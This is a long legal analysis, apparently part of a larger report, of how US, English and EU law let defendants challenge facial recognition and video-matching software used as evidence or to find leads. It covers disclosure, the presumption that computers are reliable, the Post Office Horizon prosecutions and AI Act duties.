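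*Brady* is hard to use when the defendant has not seen the evidence. In *Lynch v. State*, a Florida case from 2018, police identified a man as a drug seller from a phone photograph and a face search that returned several people. The appeals court rejected his complaint that he never received the other pictures, partly because he could not show that the other people looked like him. That would have been hard to show without the pictures. Prosecutors also decide what evidence is favourable, and they may not know how the police found the suspect. Most cases end in guilty pleas, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that prosecutors need not disclose material for challenging witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty.

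Pretrial discovery can reach further, because the defence does not have to show that an item would have changed the outcome. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 lets a defendant inspect documents and data material to preparing the defence, as well as the results of scientific tests. Prosecutors can argue that something used only as a lead is neither material to the defence nor a scientific test result. State rules vary widely, and New Jersey's are among the broadest.

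The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), a court generally may not admit an absent person's testimonial statement, roughly one made for use in a prosecution, unless that person is unavailable to testify and the defence had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), one laboratory analyst had tested suspected drugs and another testified from the first analyst's notes. The Supreme Court held that if an expert's opinion relies on an absent analyst's statements being true, the expert is presenting those statements for their truth. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

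If an analyst compared cameras 7 and 31, wrote that they showed the same man, and then left the job, a colleague might not be able to repeat that conclusion in court under *Smith*. The case is much less help to the defence in challenging the system's figure of 0.93, because lower courts have generally held that a machine is not a witness. New York's highest court took that view of DNA software in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), where the program's creator had testified. It also held that the defendant had no constitutional right to the source code.

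Andrea Roth, who later worked on draft Rule 707, criticised this approach in her 2017 article "Machine Testimony". She argued that some machines only measure, but others make claims that a jury must believe or reject, and that errors in their design, input or operation can make those claims false. Because a program cannot testify under oath, she proposed other ways to test it, including access before trial, disclosure of its inconsistent results and, where needed, testimony from its designers or operators. Courts have not adopted her reading of the Sixth Amendment. Even if they did, the right to confront witnesses would cover only evidence at trial, not the face search that led the detective to the seventh man.

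### Source code and face searches in New Jersey

New Jersey's courts have gone furthest in working out what the defence should receive. *State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned a murder prosecution that relied partly on TrueAllele, a program for analysing mixed DNA. Its maker had offered to let a defence expert inspect the source code, but only if the expert took notes by hand and accepted liability of $1 million for a breach. The maker's founder estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years.

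The appeals court ordered access to the code under a protective order. It told judges to consider whether expert testimony supports the request, how specific the request is, and how the court can protect the company's property. The prosecution wanted to use the DNA result at trial, and the defence needed the code to contest it at a *Frye* hearing.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), Judge Mawla extended this reasoning to a facial recognition search that had produced a lead. After a robbery in 2019, New Jersey analysts found no match for a face in the store's video. The New York police ran another search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses then picked him out of photo arrays. According to LexBlog's *eDiscovery Implications of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the trial court denied his request for information about the search in May 2022. The appeals court reversed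 that order and granted him all thirteen items he had requested, including the original and edited search pictures, the candidate list, the error rates, the analyst's notes and the source code. It reasoned that the reliability of the search was relevant to the quality of the whole investigation and to whether someone else was guilty.

The state's supreme court narrowed *Arteaga* on 24 June 2026 in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Justice Fasciale (2026), who had also written *Pickett*, describes a fatal shooting in Jersey City in which an informant watched surveillance footage and named two people by their nicknames. According to Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops*, officers then ran a search using pictures from the Instagram account of "Fat Daddy", and the informant confirmed that the mugshot found by the facial recognition software showed the same man.

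The prosecution had already handed over the investigation report, the Instagram photograph and the candidate list, according to the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Response to Amicus Brief* (2026). Appellate Law NJ's *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the trial court had also ordered disclosure of the thirteen *Arteaga* items, but the supreme court upheld that order only in part. Judges must now assess requests case by case, although defendants should generally receive basic information about the system, according to The Jersey Vindicator. Police must disclose their use of face recognition, but the source code is excluded, according to Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement*.

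A case-by-case approach makes sense given how differently the police used the software. In *Miles*, the informant had picked a man out before any search, and the police used the software mainly to find the legal name behind his nickname. In *Arteaga*, the software selected the face that the witnesses later saw. An error in that selection could have started the case against an innocent man and then made the witnesses more likely to misidentify him.

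### What each item could reveal

General accuracy figures cannot replace disclosure about the particular search. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that filed a brief in *Miles* with two other organisations, argued that each face search carries its own risk of error. The best algorithms rarely fail on good photographs, but a defendant needs to know which algorithm the police used and which picture they searched with. For a face search, or for a match such as the one between cameras 7 and 31, the defence could ask for the following.

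| Item | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The search image, original and edited | An operator sharpened the face or pasted in open eyes, so the software searched for a face that no camera had recorded |
| The full candidate list | Other people ranked higher or look more like the burglar, and nobody checked where they were |
| The scores and their scale | The match was weak, or the same score is common among strangers |
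| The settings, including the database searched | Someone lowered the threshold until a name appeared, or the database held only people with arrest records and could not have included the real burglar |
| The software version | The supplier's test results come from a different model |
| Validation studies | The testers used daylight pictures, or found more false matches among people who resemble the defendant |
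| The reviewer's notes | The reviewer knew where the suspect lived before choosing him, or tried five other pictures first and got five other names |
| Access to run the tool | The result does not repeat, or the tool also links camera 7 to other men in similar jackets |

The first three items would often be enough to expose a bad lead, and a lawyer can understand most of them without an expert. In *Tolbert*, the report and the centre's email alone showed that the police had a "likely match" and several candidates, regardless of Clearview's error rate.

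In most video cases, access to the tool helps the defence more than access to its source code. An expert can find a faulty rule by reading a DNA program's code, but reading a neural network's code would not explain its matches. The defence would learn more from running 500 pairs of images of different men through the tool than from studying the code for a year. The loss of source code in *Miles* may therefore matter little, provided that judges grant access for testing when the match is important. Code could still matter if the defence suspects an ordinary programming mistake, such as one that attaches the wrong name to a photograph.

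### Trade secrets and the burden on the prosecution

Suppliers often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues in her 2018 article "Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets" that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases at all. When companies sue each other, courts order them to disclose secrets under protective orders, which limit who may see the material and carry penalties for leaking it. A criminal defendant is much less likely than an opposing company to be the supplier's competitor. Wexler also argues that a privilege would let suppliers withhold relevant evidence altogether, which is more protection than trade secret law itself gives them.

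A protective order cannot rule out a leak, and the few experts able to examine such software may also work for the supplier's rivals. But a court can choose an expert with no such ties, or have the supplier's staff run the defence's test images while a defence expert watches, so that the supplier reveals only the outputs. Candidate lists and reviewers' notes contain no trade secrets. They may show innocent people's faces, but a protective order can cover those too.

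If a supplier still refuses to comply with a disclosure order, the judge usually excludes its system's output. Exclusion has no effect when the output was used only as a lead, because the prosecution never meant to present it in court. For the order to have any effect, the judge would have to restrict the evidence that came from the lead, such as the passer-by's identification, or let the defence tell the jury what the police failed to disclose.

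The other common objection is the burden. Police run many searches, and prosecutors cannot commission a validation study for every shoplifting charge. Disclosure could instead increase with the importance of the match:

- In every case where software helped lead police to the defendant, the defence would automatically get a statement that they used it, the search image, the results with their scores, the settings, the version and the reviewer's notes.
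- If the match supported a warrant or an arrest, or came before a witness's identification, the defence could also obtain the validation studies and a chance to run the tool.
- If the prosecution offered the match as proof, access to the tool would be automatic. Source code would require a specific reason, much as in *Pickett*.

The first step should be cheap, since it mostly means sending files the police already have. New Jersey gave Miles several of them without a court order. Maryland's 2024 law, which keeps face recognition results out of trials, also requires prosecutors to disclose that police used the technology. The second step would cost more, but one validation study can serve many cases if police forces share it.

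The defence can test a search only if the police keep the results. The analyst in *Archambault* did not save the twenty photographs, so no court could have ordered the prosecution to produce them. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A defendant could seldom prove bad faith by an analyst who closed the search without saving it, so a statute or police policy has to require analysts to save their searches before anyone knows which ones will matter.

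## England and Wales: computer evidence and the presumption of reliability

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly when it produced a piece of evidence, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption favours the party relying on the software. Until 2000, that party had to prove that the computer was working correctly. American law leaves it unclear who must prove that software is reliable when no expert presents its output.

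### Section 69 and its repeal

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was admissible only if the party offering it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

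The House of Lords, then the highest court, made these conditions fairly easy to meet. In *R v Shepherd* (1993), it accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, and held that a witness familiar with a computer need not be an expert on it. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), the clock in a breath-testing machine was more than an hour wrong, but the court held the printout admissible because the error had not affected the alcohol reading. Section 69 required evidence that the computer had properly processed the information it received, not that the resulting statement was true.

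In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section missed the main source of error, people entering wrong information, and that large systems were becoming too complex for anyone to certify. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have applied to computers the common-law presumption of reliability that they had long applied to mechanical instruments. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if someone shows the software may have been faulty, the burden returns to the party relying on it to prove that it worked.

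The Law Commission expected the presumption of reliability to work fairly. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) recall in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the Commission assumed a defendant would need very little evidence to rebut the presumption, and that courts would not convict someone who had no means of challenging the system.

### What went wrong with Horizon

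Both assumptions failed in the Post Office prosecutions. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran them. Courts convicted hundreds of people. A sub-postmaster could see that the accounts did not balance but not why, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports and the records of who could change branch accounts remotely. She had little hope of getting those records without first showing that Horizon might be faulty, and she needed the records to show that.

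A civil action by more than 500 claimants, *Bates v Post Office* (2019), finally established that Horizon contained defects that could cause such shortfalls. Lawal and colleagues think most of the prosecutions would have failed if the Post Office had been required to prove that the system was reliable. That is likely if the test had been demanding, but less likely under section 69 as the House of Lords had interpreted it. Fujitsu staff vouched for Horizon in some of the prosecutions, and a court that accepted a store detective's evidence about tills might well have accepted theirs. The Post Office's failure to disclose known faults did at least as much damage as the presumption.

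A defendant with independent records is in a much better position. In 2020 Peter Marrable received a summons for driving at 72 mph in a temporary 50 mph zone and used GPS data to rebut the speed camera's reading. In the burglary case, the suspect on the bus could similarly use footage from the bus's camera, but a suspect who was at home asleep would have no comparable record.

### Software that works correctly and is still wrong

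A breath-testing machine that works correctly nearly always gives an accurate reading, because engineers have tested the design against samples of known alcohol concentration. The presumption saves the prosecution from proving this again in every case. Horizon's errors occurred because the system did not work as its designers intended, so evidence of a malfunction would at least have rebutted the presumption.

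The link between cameras 7 and 31 raises a different problem, because even an accurate matching tool will produce some false matches while running exactly as designed. If the link is one of them, the defence will find no malfunction, and running the tool again on the same files will give 0.93 again. The presumption that the computer was working properly would be true, but it would not help establish whether the two figures are the same man. The danger is that a court will infer from the computer working properly that its result was right, without noticing that the result needs separate proof.

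Bringing back section 69 would not solve this problem. Under *McKeown*, the prosecution would only have to show that the tool had processed the two clips properly, which it had. Under *Shepherd*, the detective who ran the search might be a sufficient witness to this.

The problem is still largely hypothetical in English courts. In April 2025 Lawal and colleagues knew of no British case in which anyone had challenged the reliability of the police's probabilistic systems as evidence. Since the presumption discourages such challenges, the lack of them is only weak evidence that the systems are reliable.

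### What the 2025 call for evidence would cover

The ministry had asked for advice on the presumption some years earlier. IALS published that advice in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which included a plea for more resources so that the defence could challenge claims of reliability. From January to April 2025, the ministry ran its own call for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI and algorithms, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. Its examples of excluded material were messages between people, digital photographs and video footage, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones.

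Under this scheme, the reform covers the tool's link between cameras 7 and 31 but not the recording from camera 7. Lawal and colleagues likewise treat CCTV footage as ordinary digital evidence and the output of video analysis software as software-generated, even when the software analysed that footage.

The ministry's categories do not settle how to treat altered footage. The sharpened face from the alley camera is video, but software predicted much of its detail. Lawal and colleagues would exclude from the reform only recordings that a device stores without material transformation, so the reform would cover the sharpened face. They would also include data that a system generates about a file. The reform could then cover a clip's timestamp but not the clip itself, which makes sense because recorders' clocks are often wrong.

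### The 2026 amendments

Peers who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February Baroness Chakrabarti moved Amendment 61, which would have reinstated section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases, and that AI made it more dangerous. She withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated there might be another way forward.

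In March she returned with a better version, Amendment 21, printed in Parallel Parliament's record of the later debate. It would have abolished the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Unlike section 69, its test covered the reliability of the evidence and not just the operation of the machine, so evidence from a tool that worked as designed but had never been validated could have failed. Most speeding cases would have proceeded as before, since few drivers dispute the camera. The amendment's weakness was that a defendant who did not know how often the software erred might not think to challenge the evidence.

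Lord Arbuthnot, who had met Levitt, said she preferred to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. In Parallel Parliament's account of the debate on 10 March, Baroness Kidron said Levitt's concern in these meetings was that computers are now everywhere. Arbuthnot replied by citing a letter from Levitt which, by his summary, said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process. He pointed out that these countries' criminal courts had not stopped functioning. This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but a one-line summary of each country's law is weak support, especially as French and German judges otherwise weigh evidence freely.

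Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer error under the new process without proper access to the system. Lord Beamish thought the call for evidence had ended up in the "too hard to deal with" category. Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 too, and the bill became law that spring without changing the presumption.

The promised rule change has been modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers, but these would only promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers hearsay in business documents. Section 129 requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate if a machine's statement depends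 on it.

Section 129 could matter in the burglary case if someone typed camera 7's time offset into the tool, because the prosecution would then have to prove that the offset was right. But nobody typed in the 0.93, and the section does not require proof that the software drew the right conclusion from accurate information. It also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

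Even this change has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the hearsay rules. It is unclear what the ministers' discussions led to, or whether the ministry has published the summary of responses it promised in 2025. The presumption remained in force in early December 2026.

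### Grading the burden by the type of system

The practical case for keeping some presumption is strong. Courts deal with very many driving offences, and if prosecutors had to call an engineer in every speed camera case, they would soon stop bringing those cases. Many of these devices have also passed official tests, so the presumption has some basis. Lawal and colleagues accept much of this. They would place the burden of proof on the prosecution, but would let a short certificate satisfy it for routine systems unless the defence raised a specific challenge. They propose three tiers.

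| Tier | Examples | What the prosecution must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Complex probabilistic systems | Face recognition, generative AI, risk assessment | Sources of training data, error rates for demographic groups, peer-reviewed validation and expert testimony |
| Semi-automated technologies | AI-assisted video review, speed cameras combined with GPS, analysis of DNA mixtures | Proof that the operator followed the manufacturer's protocols, after which a rebuttable presumption applies |
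| Regulated, rule-based devices | Breathalysers, body-worn cameras | Proof of correct operation, such as a calibration certificate |

The middle tier is the problem for video. Its main example is software that flags drivers who seem to be holding a phone, which a person can check by looking at the picture. The burglary tool also flags footage for a person to review, so its supplier could claim the presumption. But nobody can check by eye whether two hooded figures are the same man, and a link between them is much more like a face match than a picture of a phone. Following the manufacturer's instructions would prove very little about whether that link is correct. It would be better to classify each use of a tool than the tool itself. The tool's thirty flags need little proof if the prosecution relies only on the recordings they led to, but its link between two cameras belongs in the top tier.

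### Expert evidence and the detective's eye

If an analyst presents the link, *R v Dlugosz* (2013) requires the court to be satisfied that the opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In that case, the Court of Appeal allowed experts to evaluate complex DNA mixtures without giving a statistical probability. In *R v Atkins* (2009), it allowed a facial comparison expert to say how strongly two images supported a match, although no database existed from which to calculate that strength. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, judges should consider the quality of the data, the validity of the method and the margin of uncertainty, among other factors. Accuracy is therefore relevant under English law, but the law does not always require a measured error rate or an explanation of the model.

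The prosecution may also be able to avoid mentioning the software. Under *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 2002)*, a police officer who has acquired special knowledge that the jury lacks, by spending substantial time studying footage, may identify the defendant by comparing the footage with a photograph. A detective could watch cameras 7 and 31 repeatedly because the tool linked them, come to believe that both show the same man, and tell the jury so as a personal opinion. The defence could cross-examine the detective, but the detective would have started from the link the software made.

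Procedure rules can do little about either route. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), members agreed that the rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which is a matter for the common law. This limit also casts doubt on how much the minister's preferred method could achieve. The committee favoured requiring experts to state what regulation applies to them, or that none does, but postponed a decision.

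### The Forensic Science Regulator's code

The Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, requires anyone carrying out a forensic activity it covers to validate their methods for the intended use and declare whether they have complied. The code treats CCTV recovery and specialist video analysis as separate activities, and its full requirements do not apply to every activity it defines. An analyst who compares two figures for a trial is much more likely to be doing regulated work than a detective who searches 240 hours of video for leads. The defence should therefore check how the version of the code in force at the time classified the task.

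Breach of the code does not make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take it into account. Evidence from an unvalidated tool could therefore reach the jury if the judge thought the lack of validation affected only its weight. Lawal and colleagues describe compliance in digital forensics as patchy, and warn that strict accreditation could exclude defence experts who cannot get insurance or whose new methods lack formal recognition.

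### Unfair evidence and disclosure

Section 78 of the 1984 Act lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial too unfair. It is the most direct protection for a defendant who has had no chance to test the tool, because the judge can exclude the evidence without finding that the tool malfunctioned. But the power is discretionary, and a judge who assumes that the tool is reliable may see little unfairness in admitting its output.

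Disclosure can give the defence material with which to challenge computer evidence. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence. Unlike the American rule in *Brady*, this test does not require a reasonable probability that the material would have changed the outcome. The duty can cover rejected flags and known faults in the software, even when the police used it only for leads. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Post Office accepted that where Horizon data was essential to a prosecution, it had a duty to investigate whether the data was accurate and to follow up reasonable lines of inquiry that the sub-postmaster raised. Police who rely on a supplier's match should likewise have to ask the supplier under what conditions its tool fails.

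Reforming the presumption would not affect the AI tools that the government plans to use to sort material for disclosure. If a tool marks 200 hours of CCTV as irrelevant, nobody offers that result as evidence, so no judge rules on its reliability. The risk of missing relevant footage is considerable. In the Rochester test described earlier, the software's lowest category contained about half of the body-camera footage that reviewers wanted to see.

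The 1996 Act offers a partial remedy. In the Crown Court, a defendant must set out the nature of his defence in a written statement, and the prosecution must keep its disclosure under review in light of that statement. If the man from camera 31 says that someone else broke in, his lawyers can ask the police to rerun the search for anyone who approached the jeweller's door that night, and to have an officer watch a sample of the footage the software leaves out.

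## European requirements of transparency and fair trial

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and *deployers*, such as police forces, who use them. National law still governs evidence, including what a criminal court may admit, and judges in most of continental Europe weigh evidence freely. The Act can help an accused person indirectly, because it requires providers and police to create records that a defence lawyer can then request.

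EU data protection law and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect the accused more directly than the AI Act does. Data protection law limits automated decisions about people, and Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. The Convention also binds the United Kingdom, whereas the AI Act does not.

### Which video tools are high-risk

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists the uses that count as high-risk. The first is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. A police search of custody photographs for the face from the alley camera would qualify.

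The link between cameras 7 and 31 is harder to classify. Biometric data covers physical and behavioural characteristics, so a man's build and walk may count, but his rucksack does not. The supplier could also argue that footage from forty cameras is not a reference database. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, in its guidance on biometrics, gives the example of software that finds chosen people in broadcasters' archives by comparing the recordings with a reference database, but this does not settle whether the camera footage is itself such a database.

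Annex III also covers tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A program that estimates whether a clip is a deepfake would probably qualify. The link between the cameras probably would not, because it is evidence rather than an assessment of evidence.

Some event detection may fall outside the high-risk list. The Commission's guidance says that a drone that looks for weapons or armed people at a crime scene should not count as high-risk on that basis alone, because it assesses the surroundings and not particular individuals. Yet the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* justifies strict rules for police AI on the ground that it can lead to arrest, and so can a tool that wrongly labels a clip "man forces door".

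A provider may also decide that a listed tool is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. That description fits the thirty flags much better than the link, because a detective watches the flags and accepts or rejects them. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a passage on preventing circumvention. The provider must document its assessment, and national authorities can demand to see it, but the Act gives the accused no such right.

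### Who owes what to whom

| Provision | Who owes what | What an accused person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26(6): logs | The provider must build automatic logging into the system. Provider and police must each keep the logs they control for at least six months | Ask for the logs under national disclosure rules |
| Article 13: transparency | The provider must give the police instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | Ask for the instructions, and check whether the police followed them |
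| Articles 14 and 26(2): human oversight | The provider must make oversight possible, and the police must assign competent, trained people to it | Question those people about what they checked |
| Article 26(10): recorded footage | The police must sometimes get authorisation for a search, and must document every use | Argue that the search was unlawful, and look for the record in the police file |
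| Article 26(11): notice | The police must inform people as the EU's police data directive requires, and national law can delay or restrict this | Learn about the software, perhaps late |
| Article 86: explanation | The police must explain a decision that they based on the system's output | Demand the explanation directly, subject to exceptions |

Only the requirements in the last two rows give the accused something directly. The others create material, and national procedure determines whether the defence can see it.

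The logging duty is most specific for remote biometric identification. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. This minimum does not expressly include the similarity scores, the match threshold or the lower-ranked candidates, though these would often be the most useful to the defence. Six months of storage is also short for a criminal case, and the log may be gone before the defence asks for it unless the police copy it into the case file or another law requires longer storage.

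Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a biometric identification before the police act on it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement where it would be disproportionate. Even where the requirement applies, two officers' agreement about the hooded figures on cameras 7 and 31 would prove very little.

### Searching recorded footage for a person

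The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* has the full text of the rule on identifying people in recordings, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police need authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours.

The police do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. In the burglary, they could therefore run the unknown face from the alley camera through a database without authorisation, even though this is the search most likely to bring an innocent stranger into the case. If it produced a name, they would need authorisation to search all forty cameras for the named man's face.

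If the judge refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use of the system. Deletion protects privacy but could also destroy a result that helps the defence, such as a sighting of the man on the other side of town at 02:04.

The Act also forbids the police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based *solely* on the system's output. An arrest based only on a face match would break this rule. An officer who looks at the match, agrees with it and adds that the suspect lives nearby has probably complied. The rule does not bind the trial court, and Article 26 does not require courts to exclude the results of an unlawful search.

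### The right to an explanation

Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person can demand an explanation of a deployer's decision based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision.

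An accused person could use this to ask why the police arrested him. It would seldom help him contest a conviction, because the court that convicted him did not deploy the system. The police could also comply without saying much about the software. They might write that the tool linked cameras 7 and 31 with a score of 0.93, that two officers agreed, and that the police then found his address. This would describe the tool's role truthfully but not explain the score.

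Article 86 also gives way to exceptions in EU or national law, and criminal investigation is an obvious area for them.

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. It did not change the wording of Annex III or of the provisions in the table.

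The provider and police users of a system put on the market before December 2027 have even longer, until 2 August 2030, if its design does not change significantly. The first sale of that model sets the date, so a police force could buy an identical copy in 2029 and still benefit. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the Act as taking full effect in 2028, which is too early for many police systems. But suppliers often retrain their models, and a large enough change would end the grace period.

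Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. If a defendant relies on Article 86 today, police could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027, and that the grace period covers their existing tools in any case.

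Most of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One, aimed at services such as Clearview's, forbids AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV.

### Ligue des droits humains: opaque screening of passengers

The EU Court of Justice considered opaque software, though not video, in *Ligue des droits humains*, decided in June 2022. Kuşkonmaz explains in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* that the case concerned a directive on using air passengers' data against terrorism and serious crime. Authorities compared the data with criteria meant to pick out suspicious travellers.

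The Court upheld a narrowed version of the directive but held that it did not allow self-learning systems that could change the criteria, or their weight, without human intervention or review. The Court said that, given the opacity of AI, "it might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. Rotenberg (2022) calls this a red line for machine learning. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the scope of the ban as debatable.

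The narrower reading seems better. The directive required authorities to fix the criteria in advance, and a system that rewrites its own criteria does not meet that condition. Most video tools do not change themselves between releases, so the ban as worded would not cover them.

The Court's concern about remedies applies much more readily to video evidence. It held that when someone challenges a decision based on such screening, the reviewing court must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them, and the person affected must normally be able to do so too. A man arrested because software linked footage from two cameras has the same need, but inspecting the "criteria" in a neural network would tell him almost nothing.

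The Court also considered accuracy, noting that human review had found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. It therefore relied on individual human review as a safeguard. Such review works reasonably well when an official can compare a passenger's name and date of birth with other records, but much less well when the official must compare two hooded figures in video.

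### Dun & Bradstreet: what a meaningful explanation contains

The second judgment concerned an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because, according to an automated assessment, she was not creditworthy. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it disclosed even suggested that her credit was very good.

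The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the person must be able to understand the decision in order to contest it.

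The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have altered the result. Such a counterfactual explanation is much easier to produce for a score based on age, sex and address than for a match between two videos.

The company had also claimed a trade secret. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the solution as *in camera* proceedings, in which the company gives the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A criminal court could do the same with a supplier's test results, though a judge who examines them alone may miss what a defence expert would notice.

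The judgment does not directly apply to the burglary, because police work on crime is governed by Directive 2016/680, not the GDPR. The directive restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but its right of access does not mention the logic involved. Only a recital, part of the directive's introductory text, refers to obtaining an explanation. Police may also restrict access to protect an investigation, in which case the person can ask the data protection authority to check the processing. Schröder's *Effective judicial remedy against the competent supervisory authority* discusses a 2023 judgment on the right to challenge that authority in court.

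BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that "explanation" has the same meaning in Article 86 of the AI Act as in the GDPR. If courts agree, the Act could extend the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard to police decisions. However, Article 86 requires an explanation only of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is narrower than the *Dun & Bradstreet* requirement to explain the procedure and principles behind a score.

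### When a breach of EU law affects the evidence

None of this determines what a criminal court should do with an unlawful or unexplained match. Criminal procedure is primarily a national responsibility, although Forget argues in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* that the Court's data protection judgments encroach on it.

The Court of Justice's judgment in *Prokuratuur* (2021) could matter for video evidence. An Estonian court had convicted a woman of theft and other offences partly on the basis of phone records. The Court of Justice held that a criminal court must disregard information obtained in breach of EU law if the accused cannot comment effectively on it, it belongs to a field the judges do not know, and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on their findings.

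The link between cameras 7 and 31 could meet all three conditions if it is the main evidence and the defence has no access to the tool. But the rule covers the link only if the police broke EU law to obtain it, for example by searching for a named man without the required authorisation once Article 26(10) applies. A lawful search that produced an unreliable match would not trigger the rule.

### Yalçınkaya: access to the data behind digital evidence

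The European Court of Human Rights looks first at the fairness of the trial rather than at the software. Its main judgment on digital evidence is *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (September 2023). A Turkish court had convicted Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, chiefly because the authorities said he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained data from the app's server. The defence asked for the raw data and an independent examination of it, but the courts provided neither and did not properly explain why.

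The European Court of Human Rights assesses whether the proceedings as a whole were fair. It does not normally decide whether evidence is admissible or whether a defendant is guilty. The accused must have had a real opportunity to challenge the authenticity of the evidence and oppose its use, and the court considers whether the way the authorities obtained it casts doubt on its reliability. The court has said that electronic evidence raises particular difficulties because it is easier to alter and requires specialised technology to collect and analyse. However, it saw no reason to apply the guarantees of a fair trial more strictly or more leniently to such evidence.

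The European Court of Human Rights found that the Turkish proceedings had been unfair. It did not give every defendant a right to all the raw data, since national security, for example, may justify withholding some of it. If data is withheld, the national court must give reasons and compensate for the disadvantage to the defence, for example by having the data independently checked. National courts must also answer the defence's specific objections.

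The history of ByLock shows why access matters. In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that 11,480 phone numbers had been wrongly linked to the app because other apps had connected users to ByLock's server without their knowledge. The connection records were genuine, but the conclusion that these users had chosen ByLock was false. A re-identification tool can make a similar mistake by concluding that two genuine recordings show the same person when they do not.

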